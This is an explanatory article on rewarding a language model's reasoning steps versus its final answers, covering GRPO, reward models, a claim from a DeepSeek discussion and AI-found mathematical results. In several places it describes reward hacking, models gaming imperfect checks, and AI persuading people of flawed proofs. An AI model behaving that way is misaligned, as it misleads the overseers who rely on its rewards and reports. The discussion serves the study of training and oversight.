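# Process supervision and outcome supervision: whether people limit the first and the model limits the second

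## Training a model by rewarding its steps or its final result

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of training a language model to solve problems that take several steps. Under process supervision, the reward depends on the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning or actions. Under outcome supervision, it depends only on the final result, such as whether a number matches an answer key or a program passes its tests. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two at DeepMind on grade-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Interest shifted towards outcome supervision in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned much of its reasoning through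 rewards for right answers. A claim then circulated that people limit process supervision, because they cannot imagine every good step, while only the model's own ability limits outcome supervision.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a rule that gives each possible next step a probability is called a policy. A step can be larger than a token. Uesato and colleagues treated each line of a solution as one step, so their policy took in the problem and the lines so far and produced the next line. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the three lines of a solution have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model will write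 that solution about once in a hundred tries.

Most of those lines are chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A judge could not assess the model's steps without it.

Training runs as a cycle. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a person or program scores them, and an update shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its probabilities) so that high-scoring attempts become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the update to a product of two factors:

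change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Ψ measures how good the action turned out to be. A positive Ψ raises the action's probability and a negative Ψ lowers it. Training can reinforce only what the model has already written, because the formula doesn't supply better actions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to imitate existing solutions, often written by people.

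### One number at the end, or one for each step

Write x for the problem, z₁, …, zₙ for the steps and y for the final result. An outcome reward is then a single number:

R = r(x, y)

A process reward is a sum, in which rₜ scores step t in the light of the problem and the steps before it:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives both formulas in nearly this form, with an outcome reward of 1 if a verifier accepts the result and 0 if it does not. The first formula does not include the steps, so two attempts that reach the same result earn the same reward. Under the second, an attempt can earn some reward for sound steps even if its final answer is wrong, which *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) counts as an advantage of step rewards.

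Outcome rewards are often easy to automate. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it puts its answer in a marked box, and a short program checks whether the answer is 77. For code, a test suite runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. Lightman and colleagues saw no comparably simple way to automate this for steps, so they paid people to score the steps in about 75,000 solutions. A large training run involves far more solutions than that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates, with 512 in each.

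Developers close that gap with reward models, which learn from a limited set of labels and can then score any number of attempts. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score a whole solution by whether its result is right. They are easy to confuse because an ORM can also produce a number at every step. Uesato and colleagues had both of their reward models write "correct" or "incorrect" after each line, but the training labels differed. For the ORM, every line of an attempt had the same label, based on whether the final answer matched the answer key. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake, and each line's label recorded whether the steps so far were right.

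To compare whole solutions, a PRM's step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, and the product is the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Three steps scored at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give about 0.17, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. PRMs can also score steps outside mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers uses in code, robotics and software agents.

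### Which step deserves the credit

A single reward for a long attempt doesn't show which part earned it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines this credit assignment problem as determining which actions are responsible for the rewards that a learner observes. Suppose a forty-line solution has one mistake, in line 31, that makes the answer wrong. The outcome reward is 0, and the thirty correct lines before the mistake get the same reward as the mistake itself. Over many attempts this partly evens out, since correct lines also appear in successful attempts and the mistake mostly does not, but averaging takes many samples.

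Outcome supervision works worst on hard problems. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" adds little information, as Lightman and colleagues point out. Their labellers stopped at the first incorrect step, which makes the two kinds of supervision easy to compare. For a correct solution, both give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect one, process supervision also shows where the first error is and that the steps before it were sound.

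Some remedies need no step labels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys them and sorts them partly by the size of the unit that receives credit, from a span of reasoning up to one agent among several that work together. An older remedy is a value model, a second network that predicts from a partial attempt how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises after a step, the step gets credit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training chatbots, works this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two drawbacks of value models. A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Also, in a long chain of thought, the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, so a partial attempt is a poor guide to the final reward.

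### GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model and compares attempts with one another. The current model writes a group of n attempts at the same question; for DeepSeek-R1-Zero the group was 16. Each attempt gets a reward, r₁ to rₙ. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

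Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of attempt i, and it serves as Ψ in the update. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

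Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division for this reason, but notes that questions with only one or two successes, which may be the most instructive, would then count for less.

Two brakes keep the update from overshooting. For each attempt, GRPO maximises

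min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

averaged over the group. ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the price of moving.

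In this version every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the mistake in line 31 or to a correct line. But *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO, in which a PRM scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If the normalised scores of a three-step attempt are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the tokens of the first step get −0.5, those of the second −1.0 and those of the third −1.5. The bad step receives the largest penalty, but the good steps before it are penalised too.

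DeepSeek chose outcome supervision for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model received 1 or 0 for its answer, plus a format reward for placing its reasoning between marked tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training against one is prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers did not want. It also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine automatically. The reward for the full DeepSeek-R1 also included the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Its reward therefore depended a little on the reasoning text, but neither the format reward nor the language term depended on whether a step was right.

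### Two small cases

The two rewards can differ even on school arithmetic. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 in each number. The answer is right but the step is invalid, since striking out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, and 13/34 is about 0.38. The attempt still earns the full outcome reward. If some other attempts in its group fail, GRPO then makes every token in it more likely, including the ones that cancel the sixes. A judge of steps should object to the cancellation, but may miss it. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells Haim Shapira's story of cancelling the sixes in front of a class of engineering students, who made no comment for more than a minute and a half.

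The harm done by the undeserved reward depends on the other questions in the training set. Apart from trivial cases such as 20/30, cancelling digits works for only four two-digit fractions below 1 (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), so a model that did this would mostly be wrong on a broad set of fractions, and training would suppress the habit. Flawed reasoning is more likely to earn the reward on multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 22,000 of them in the sciences, with four to eight options each, so a blind guess would be rewarded at least one time in eight. Uesato and colleagues measured "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contains at least one wrong step. They reported it separately because checking the final answer cannot filter out such solutions.

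A model asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 might pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, find fifty pairs that each make 101, and multiply to get 5,050. Every step is valid and the answer is correct, so the outcome reward is 1. But a step judge who expects the model to add the numbers in order will look for the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Because 101 is not one of them, the judge may mark the first line wrong, and process supervision would then train the model away from the better method.

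Whether that happens depends on the rule the judge follows. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution but told them to mark a step only if it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. Neither condition applies to pairing. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer but withheld reference solutions, so as not to bias them towards one path. A judge who asks whether each step is true will accept the pairing; the mistake can happen only if the judge compares the steps with a solution already in mind.

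### Rewarding, choosing and watching

A judgement of a step or a result can serve as a reward, but it also has other uses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists three main applications of reward models: supplying rewards in reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and choosing among sampled answers. The first two change the model. In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues had the model write 96 attempts per problem, kept attempts with the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. This makes successful attempts more likely, much as an explicit reward would.

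Choosing among finished answers does not change the model. It writes N attempts, a reward model ranks them, and the user sees the top one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used its reward models only to rank solutions from one fixed model, and did not train that model with reinforcement learning. Its finding that a PRM picks better than an ORM is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when a PRM supplies the reward. A flawed reward model used for ranking can pick a bad answer, but only from those the model would have written anyway. With a very large N, the search for a top score may also find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If the same reward model supplies rewards during training, repeated updates shift what the model writes towards whatever the flaw favours.

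A developer can reward only the final result and still monitor every step. A person or a program reads the chain of thought, perhaps for signs that the model will cheat on its tests, but no score from this reading is used in training. DeepSeek's format reward partly served to support monitoring, since its tags set the reasoning apart for later analysis.

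## The claim, where it comes from and what it assumes

The claim goes back to a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek on 26 January 2025, days after R1 came out. Guangmi Li, founder and chief executive of the Chinese investment firm Shixiang, organised the discussion, and notes from it appeared on WeChat. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, report that dozens of AI researchers, investors and industry insiders attended. The Low Down's *Why big techs didn't use the DeepSeek approach*, another English version of the notes, places the meeting in Beijing and puts attendance at "more than 10 people".

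The speakers are anonymous. According to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, a third version, the discussion does not represent the views of any particular person or institution. The participants discussed DeepSeek as outsiders and relied partly on guesswork and hearsay. One had heard, for instance, that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, labelled training data himself. The claim is therefore an opinion from people in the field, and the notes include no experiment to support it.

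### The sentence and its translations

The claim is point 46 of the notes. Schneider and colleagues left points 18 to 48 out of the free part of their newsletter, so Cosmia Nebula translated them separately in *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek*. The first half of the claim is "The upper limit of process supervision is the human." The reason given is that people "can't imagine many weird corner cases", meaning odd situations that few would think of in advance. The other translations agree on the substance, although The Low Down has "many things humans simply cannot foresee", which broadens the reason from odd cases to anything unforeseen.

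The translations differ on whether the model limits outcome supervision or outcome supervision limits the model. Cosmia Nebula's version reads, "As for the limit of the model itself? That's outcome supervision." A heading in The Low Down gives the upper limit of outcome supervision as "the model itself", but in the text below it, outcome supervision "sets the upper limit for model performance". In Geopolitechs, outcome supervision "determines the model's ceiling".

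So outcome supervision either takes a model as far as the model's own ability allows, or fixes how far the model can go. When a model stops improving, the developer needs a stronger base model (the model before this training) if the limit is the model's ability, or better problems and checks if the limit is the supervision. Other points in the notes support both readings. One participant said that GRPO works only if the base model is already smart enough, since it may make a dozen attempts before getting one right. Another remark was that the quality of the final model depends on the quality of the validation. The version of the claim that circulated treats the model's ability as the limit and adds the word "only", which is in none of the translations.

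### The participants' own qualifications

The participants worried more about reward hacking in process supervision than about a judge's lack of imagination, and they spent more time discussing it. A model can push its step rewards very high while learning nothing. In their view, the danger comes from any gap between the step scores and real correctness, and nobody had a mature way to build a neural reward model that resists exploitation. The two objections are separate because hacking exploits a judge who approves bad steps, while a judge without imagination rejects good ones. A stricter judge would help with hacking but would reject more good steps.

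The participants also described a case that favours step rewards, in which a model writes 1,000 attempts at a hard mathematics problem and none comes close. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for outcome supervision with an automatic check, cannot improve the model in this case because it needs at least one success. A passable step reward could still move the model in the right direction, depending on how hard the problem is and how reliable the step scores are. The participants did not think labelling steps was especially difficult. According to Cosmia Nebula, they said that people just don't want to do it, and that it may be a promising direction.

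The participants also warned about outcome supervision, using AlphaZero for comparison. This DeepMind program learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss under fixed rules, so the reward is clear. Developers of language models began with mathematics and code because answers there are comparatively easy to check. If the rules of the check are not good enough, they said, the model will satisfy the rules and produce something nobody wanted. A poor outcome check can therefore spoil the result even when the model is very capable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's ability is the only limit.

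They also said that reinforcement learning had made R1's choices more accurate without pushing the boundaries of intelligence. They thought R1 was no more efficient than "Consensus 32", apparently the practice of sampling 32 answers and taking the most common one. This broadly fits the wording of the claim, since a model limited by its own ability would stop improving when it reached that limit. But it makes the claim much less appealing, because its appeal depends on that limit being a long way off.

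### DeepSeek's hypothesis about human reasoning

DeepSeek's researchers proposed a similar idea in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, dated January 2026. They hypothesised that reasoning patterns defined by people may limit a model's exploration, and argued that human examples limit how well a model that imitates them can perform. The introduction to the original paper of January 2025 does not contain this hypothesis, so the participants in Shixiang's discussion can't have taken it from there. The original does describe a related choice about the prompt for R1-Zero, which asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, to observe what developed without one.

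The hypothesis concerns supervised fine-tuning. The reason, given in an appendix to the revised paper, is that the solutions people write often omit reflection and verification. A textbook solution rarely shows the author doubting a line and going back to it. A model that imitates such solutions learns to omit these steps too, so DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero.

When a model is trained to imitate human reasoning, people supply the steps, and training makes those steps more likely at the expense of all others. Under process supervision, the model writes its own steps and a person accepts or rejects them. Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in order will write a solution that teaches an imitating model nothing about pairing them (1 with 100, 2 with 99), but may still approve the pairing when a model proposes it. DeepSeek's hypothesis could therefore be entirely right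 about imitation and still give us little evidence about process supervision.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed in any case. For the full R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long chains of thought, some of which human annotators had refined. The resulting version, Dev1, solved 59.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while R1-Zero solved 77.9%. That looks like strong support, but Dev1 had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek blamed the small size of the fine-tuning set. Dev2, the version after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, makes for a fairer comparison:

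| Test | R1-Zero (no human examples first) | Dev2 (examples, then reinforcement learning) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese school olympiad | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 50.0% | 63.5% |

If the examples narrowed what the model could find, they did so in mathematics and science but not in programming. The two training runs differed in other ways, such as an extra reward for keeping to one language, so even the gap in mathematics may have another cause.

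R1-Zero also started from human patterns. The appendix describes its exploration as "independent of human priors", but its base model had trained on web pages and e-books containing a large amount of written reasoning. Some of the web pages included answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning moved away from those patterns only where the reward favoured it.

### Four assumptions behind the claim

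The notes give the claim and a one-line reason. To get from the reason to the conclusion takes four assumptions:

1. A person decides which steps are rewarded.
2. People approve only steps they could have imagined.
3. An outcome reward leaves the steps free.
4. The outcome check passes all good solutions and only those.

Suppose all four hold, and the model writes a good solution with one step that no person would have thought of. Under process supervision, a person judges that step and rejects it, so the solution gets a lower reward than a conventional one, and repeated updates make the model less likely to write it. Under outcome supervision, the reward does not depend on the steps. The solution is good, so it passes the check and gets the full reward. The same is true of every good solution the model can write, so the only remaining limit is what it can write.

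Even then, process supervision could fully reward a solution that nobody would have found unaided. The assumption about imagination applies to single steps, and a person might find each of a thousand steps ordinary but never have thought of putting them together in that order. To rule this out, we would have to assume that people reject any combination of steps they could not have imagined, which is much harder to believe of a judge who looks at one step at a time.

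The two halves of the claim can also fail separately. If a program scores the steps, a person no longer decides which ones earn a reward, so the argument against process supervision does not apply in this form. The argument also fails if people can recognise a good step that they would not have invented. Researchers disagree on this point. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton warn against human prejudgement of a model's actions, while the research organisation Ought recommended supervising the process instead of the outcome.

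The claim that the model limits outcome supervision depends on the reward and the check. A developer who adds a reward term for the length or language of the chain of thought no longer leaves the steps entirely free. A check that a lucky guess can pass also lets through bad solutions.

### Four sets of solutions

The argument is easier to test with four sets. Here a solution means a whole attempt, with its steps as well as its result.

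- **H** contains the solutions whose every step the judge would approve.
- **M** contains those the model samples often enough to learn from.
- **C** contains those that pass the outcome check.
- **S** contains those that are in fact good.

According to the claim, process supervision finds only solutions in both M and H (M ∩ H), while outcome supervision finds every solution in both M and C (M ∩ C). The assumption about the outcome check is that C and S are the same set, so outcome supervision finds every good solution in M, including any that process supervision could find. It does better only if M also contains a good solution outside H, which is one the model can write but its judge would reject. Otherwise, the two methods have the same good solutions to learn from.

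The sum from 1 to 100 shows how the sets can come apart. Suppose that the judge approves only correct running totals and that the outcome check looks for 5,050 in a marked box:

| Attempt | In H | In M | In C | In S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds in order and boxes 5,050 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pairs 1 with 100 and so on, and boxes 5,050 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adds in order with two slips that cancel out, and boxes 5,050 | no | yes | yes | no |
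| Adds in order and reaches 5,050, but leaves out the box | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fits two staircases of blocks into a 100 by 101 rectangle, halves its area and boxes 5,050 | no | no | yes | yes |

Outcome supervision rewards the pairing, which this judge rejects, but it also rewards the two slips. It does not reward the sound solution without a box, which the judge would approve. Neither method can reinforce the staircase solution, because the model almost never writes it in this example.

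M ∩ H is a simplification in one respect, because an attempt outside H can still earn some reward for the steps the judge approved. Process supervision can therefore teach a model something even when every attempt fails, as in the participants' example of 1,000 failed attempts.

M also grows during training. A three-step solution that the model writes about once in a hundred tries has a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 attempts. If practice on other problems raises the probabilities of its steps to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the model writes it about one time in four, and the chance rises to 99%. In this way, solutions that were very unlikely to appear at the start can become likely enough to appear in a group, as long as they share steps with solutions that earn rewards sooner.

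The growth of M complicates the comparison, since M ∩ H and M ∩ C refer to the same M only at the start. From the first update onwards, each reward changes the model differently, and what the model can sample later depends on what was rewarded earlier. Step rewards might lead a model through a hard problem to solutions it would never have reached with outcome rewards. Process supervision could then find more good solutions in the end, even if the judge accepts only a narrow range of steps. But it could also teach the model to avoid the steps from which the best solutions start.

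### Three meanings of "limit"

How far either method can go depends on what "limit" means. One meaning is the best solution that training could reach with no bound on time or computing power. A language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write any solution that fits within its maximum length, so M would exclude almost nothing. A participant in Shixiang's discussion made a related remark, that a model with an infinitely long chain of thought could in theory carry out computations of any complexity. In this sense, the model's ability hardly limits outcome supervision and the outcome check becomes the limit, while H would still limit process supervision.

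A developer usually cares about a second meaning, the best solution training reaches with a given amount of computing power. Suppose the model writes a certain solution once in a billion attempts. If R1-Zero had spent all of its roughly 5.3 million training attempts on this one problem without improving, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of writing that solution even once. In this second sense, the limit depends heavily on both the model's ability and how much it learns from each attempt, and it may learn more from a good step reward than from an outcome reward.

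The claim appears to use "limit" in two senses. Its objection to process supervision, that people cannot imagine some steps, would hold however much computing power a developer had. But the model's ability limits outcome supervision mainly when attempts are scarce. A fair comparison must give both methods unlimited attempts or the same budget.

In a third sense, the limit is what an overseer, the person responsible for the model's work, can vouch for. An overseer who has understood and approved every step can explain why a solution is right, while one who has only an outcome check can vouch for whatever that check establishes. Sometimes that is enough. If a model splits a large number into two factors, multiplying them shows whether it succeeded, however strange its method. But a plan for managing a forest over fifty years has no result to check when someone must decide whether to adopt it.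 The overseer can only examine the reasoning, and so can't vouch for a plan that depends on a step nobody understands, even if the plan is good.

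## Whether people must imagine a good step before they can approve it

The claim's second assumption is that people approve only steps they could have imagined, but recognising a good step is different from imagining one. People imagine a step when they produce it unaided, and recognise a good step when they judge it correctly after another person or a model has produced it. A chess player who overlooks a winning move will often see why it wins once the opponent plays it. If people can recognise much more than they can imagine, then H, the set of solutions whose every step the judge would approve, is much larger than the set of solutions the judge could write.

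In 2026, AI models solved several mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades. Experts then had to judge steps they had not found themselves, and some described the experience.

### Steps that experts had missed

The gap between finding and checking is widest for the Jacobian conjecture. It is about maps from one list of complex numbers to another of the same length, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close together have different outputs. According to the conjecture, points far apart must then have different outputs too.

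On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which came out of work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can differentiate and multiply polynomials can confirm this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives an independent computer check dated the same day.

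Finding the map was much harder. As Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the determinant of a map of this degree could have more than a thousand terms that vary with the inputs. All of them must cancel, but the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians accepted the map before they understood it. They soon found that it comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why three points share an output. Even then, Tao had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one of the coincidences that make the construction work.

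But the counterexample is a finished result, so confirming it is more like checking an outcome than judging steps. The unit distance problem is a better test because its solution is a proof, which readers must follow line by line. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement, a square grid, gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε above 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved this. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof, with comments. In that version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

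OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to look at the proof because he knew the number theory in it, and he quickly convinced himself that it was correct. The mathematicians also improved the proof. The model had used many prime numbers in its construction, and Will Sawin saw after reading it that one prime was enough.

Before the proof existed, the same experts would probably have advised against its approach. The points of Erdős's grid can be read as whole numbers in a number system that includes the square root of −1. The obvious generalisation is to choose another number system, keep it fixed, and let the numbers grow. Sawin shows that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. The model instead kept the size of the numbers bounded and used a sequence of increasingly complicated systems.

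Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample from a family of number systems of limited complexity. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, which was the decisive step, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time to think through, and he passed over it. Imagining the step was not enough for him to approve it. Timothy Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, but he recognised the disproof as worthy of a leading journal, so he did not need to imagine it before approving it.

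The difference lies in what the experts were judging. A trained reader can usually check whether a line of a proof is valid, but has to guess how promising a decision about where to look for a proof is. The model's chain of thought contained many such decisions, including the remark that "Number fields deserve a closer look". Arul Shankar reports that most of the reasoning was an attempt to construct a counterexample to a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. A judge who marked steps by how promising they seemed might have penalised most of this reasoning, while one who marked only errors would have had no reason to object to the attempt.

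Experience can make such a judge stricter, because someone who has seen several versions of an idea fail has good reason to rate the next one lower, even if it is the one that works. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² operations, and decades of work had improved on it so little that computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that nobody could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered it to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers so that it performs only the operations needed for the entries that matter. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked, from 1981, has a structure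 that lets the algorithm skip many operations.

Recognising one good step can also lead experts to find others. After seeing the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified it, strengthened it and applied it to other problems. With Claude they also generated versions with slightly better exponents, but left them out because they were much more complicated. About six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. They used the same approach to disprove the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any odd count of numbers from five up, where Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to make progress.

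### How much checking people can do

These judges had unusually good conditions. Nine specialists concentrated on one proof, and a complete version of it fits in a few pages. Victor Wang thought people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the argument had been somewhat longer. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026. Having nine experts read each one would take about 6,500 readings. A training run can involve millions of attempts. Most are at much easier problems, but the people who label steps are not usually the world's leading specialists, and they don't have a weekend for each solution.

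People can also approve work that is wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this. Wood also doubts that the unit distance construction was beyond people. She believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's, but experts had no reason to look.

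In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some problems are for computers. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who had proposed the hypothesis with a colleague, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* that AI now looks likely to do most of the solving and leave people the verifying and explaining, at least "until next year". He also regretted that a person had not found the disproof, because a person could have explained the thinking behind it. That explanation would help a judge who otherwise receives only the finished argument.

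### Learning to recognise stronger play

Board games offer another kind of evidence because programs have long played them better than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether top players could learn ideas that only a program had used. They searched AlphaZero's internal workings for chess concepts largely absent from human games. They selected teachable concepts by checking whether a weaker version of the program improved after training on example positions.

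Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and solved new positions of the same kind. Their results improved between the first stage and the last, though with only four players, some of this could be chance or practice. The way the concepts were selected matters more for the second assumption, because a concept that no weaker player could learn from examples would never have reached the grandmasters. The study therefore shows that people can learn to judge some superhuman ideas, but it doesn't show what share of them.

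Evidence from Go covers many more players but is less controlled. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare each move with the alternatives, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and a larger share of those moves were good. Since this is a comparison over time, other changes in the game could have contributed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can approve only what they already had in mind, because these players changed what they were willing to play.

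In both games, the players learned from a program that could already distinguish good moves from bad because games end in wins and losses. A judge in process supervision may have to approve a strange step before anyone knows whether it works, which the professionals did not have to do with AlphaGo's moves.

### Judging before and after the consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that experts limit a model's performance when they rate its proposed actions without seeing the results. The model learns to do what the experts expect to work, so it cannot discover better strategies that they underrate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend on the effects of actions in the world instead. People can still provide these rewards. For example, someone can eat a cake and report whether it was good, whereas an expert who rates the recipe is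 prejudging the cake.

The argument needs only a weaker form of the second assumption. The baking expert may easily imagine a cake with an odd ingredient but wrongly expect it to taste bad, so the limit is the expert's ability to predict the result. A judge can still prefer the best of a hundred proposed recipes without being able to write any of them. Training on the judge's ratings could therefore produce better recipes than the judge's own, but it would miss good recipes that look bad on paper.

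The timing matters less in mathematics, because a valid line of proof stays valid whatever comes after it, so a reader can approve it at once. Whether the line will be useful depends on its consequences, and experts changed their view of the unit distance construction once they had seen what it led to. Silver and Sutton's objection is therefore strong against judges who rate how promising a step is, but weak against those who only look for errors.

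Ought had argued for the opposite policy in 2022, mainly for tasks such as long-range forecasting, public policy and planning, where results come too late to train on. If developers could train only on quick results, Ought expected AI to become better at holding people's attention than at helping them make wise decisions. It also argued that a capable system would eventually game any outcome measure that only approximates what people want.

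People often trust a process without having seen its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, although nobody had launched one before. Ought uses this example and wants to build AI systems similarly, by dividing long tasks into short ones that people can demonstrate or judge. A system asked whether iron supplements help a particular person might first clarify the question, then search for studies, discard those with serious flaws or unsuitable participants, and combine the rest.

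Silver and Sutton would probably answer that the best way to review studies may not divide into steps that people recognise. Ought concedes much of this. It writes that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system to improve one final score, could almost always do better on that score, and that such systems had beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the better training signal depends on when a trustworthy result arrives. If it arrives soon enough to train on, judging the steps without it wastes information. A thirty-year forecast gives no result in time, so a person's view of the reasoning may be the best signal available.

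### Free thinking and approved actions

A judge can supervise a model's process without approving every thought it has. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines a version of process supervision that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The model works on a project in stages. At each stage it thinks in a sealed environment, with no time limit, internet access or contact with people, and then prints a proposal for its next action. It might think for five hours and then propose sending a single email.

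People audit a random selection of the proposals and judge how good each one seems, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives. Their judgement becomes the training signal, which affects only the thinking that led to the proposal, back to the end of the previous stage. If the email later brings in money or influence, training does not reward the model for it. Byrnes agrees that this removes one way a model could learn to seek power.

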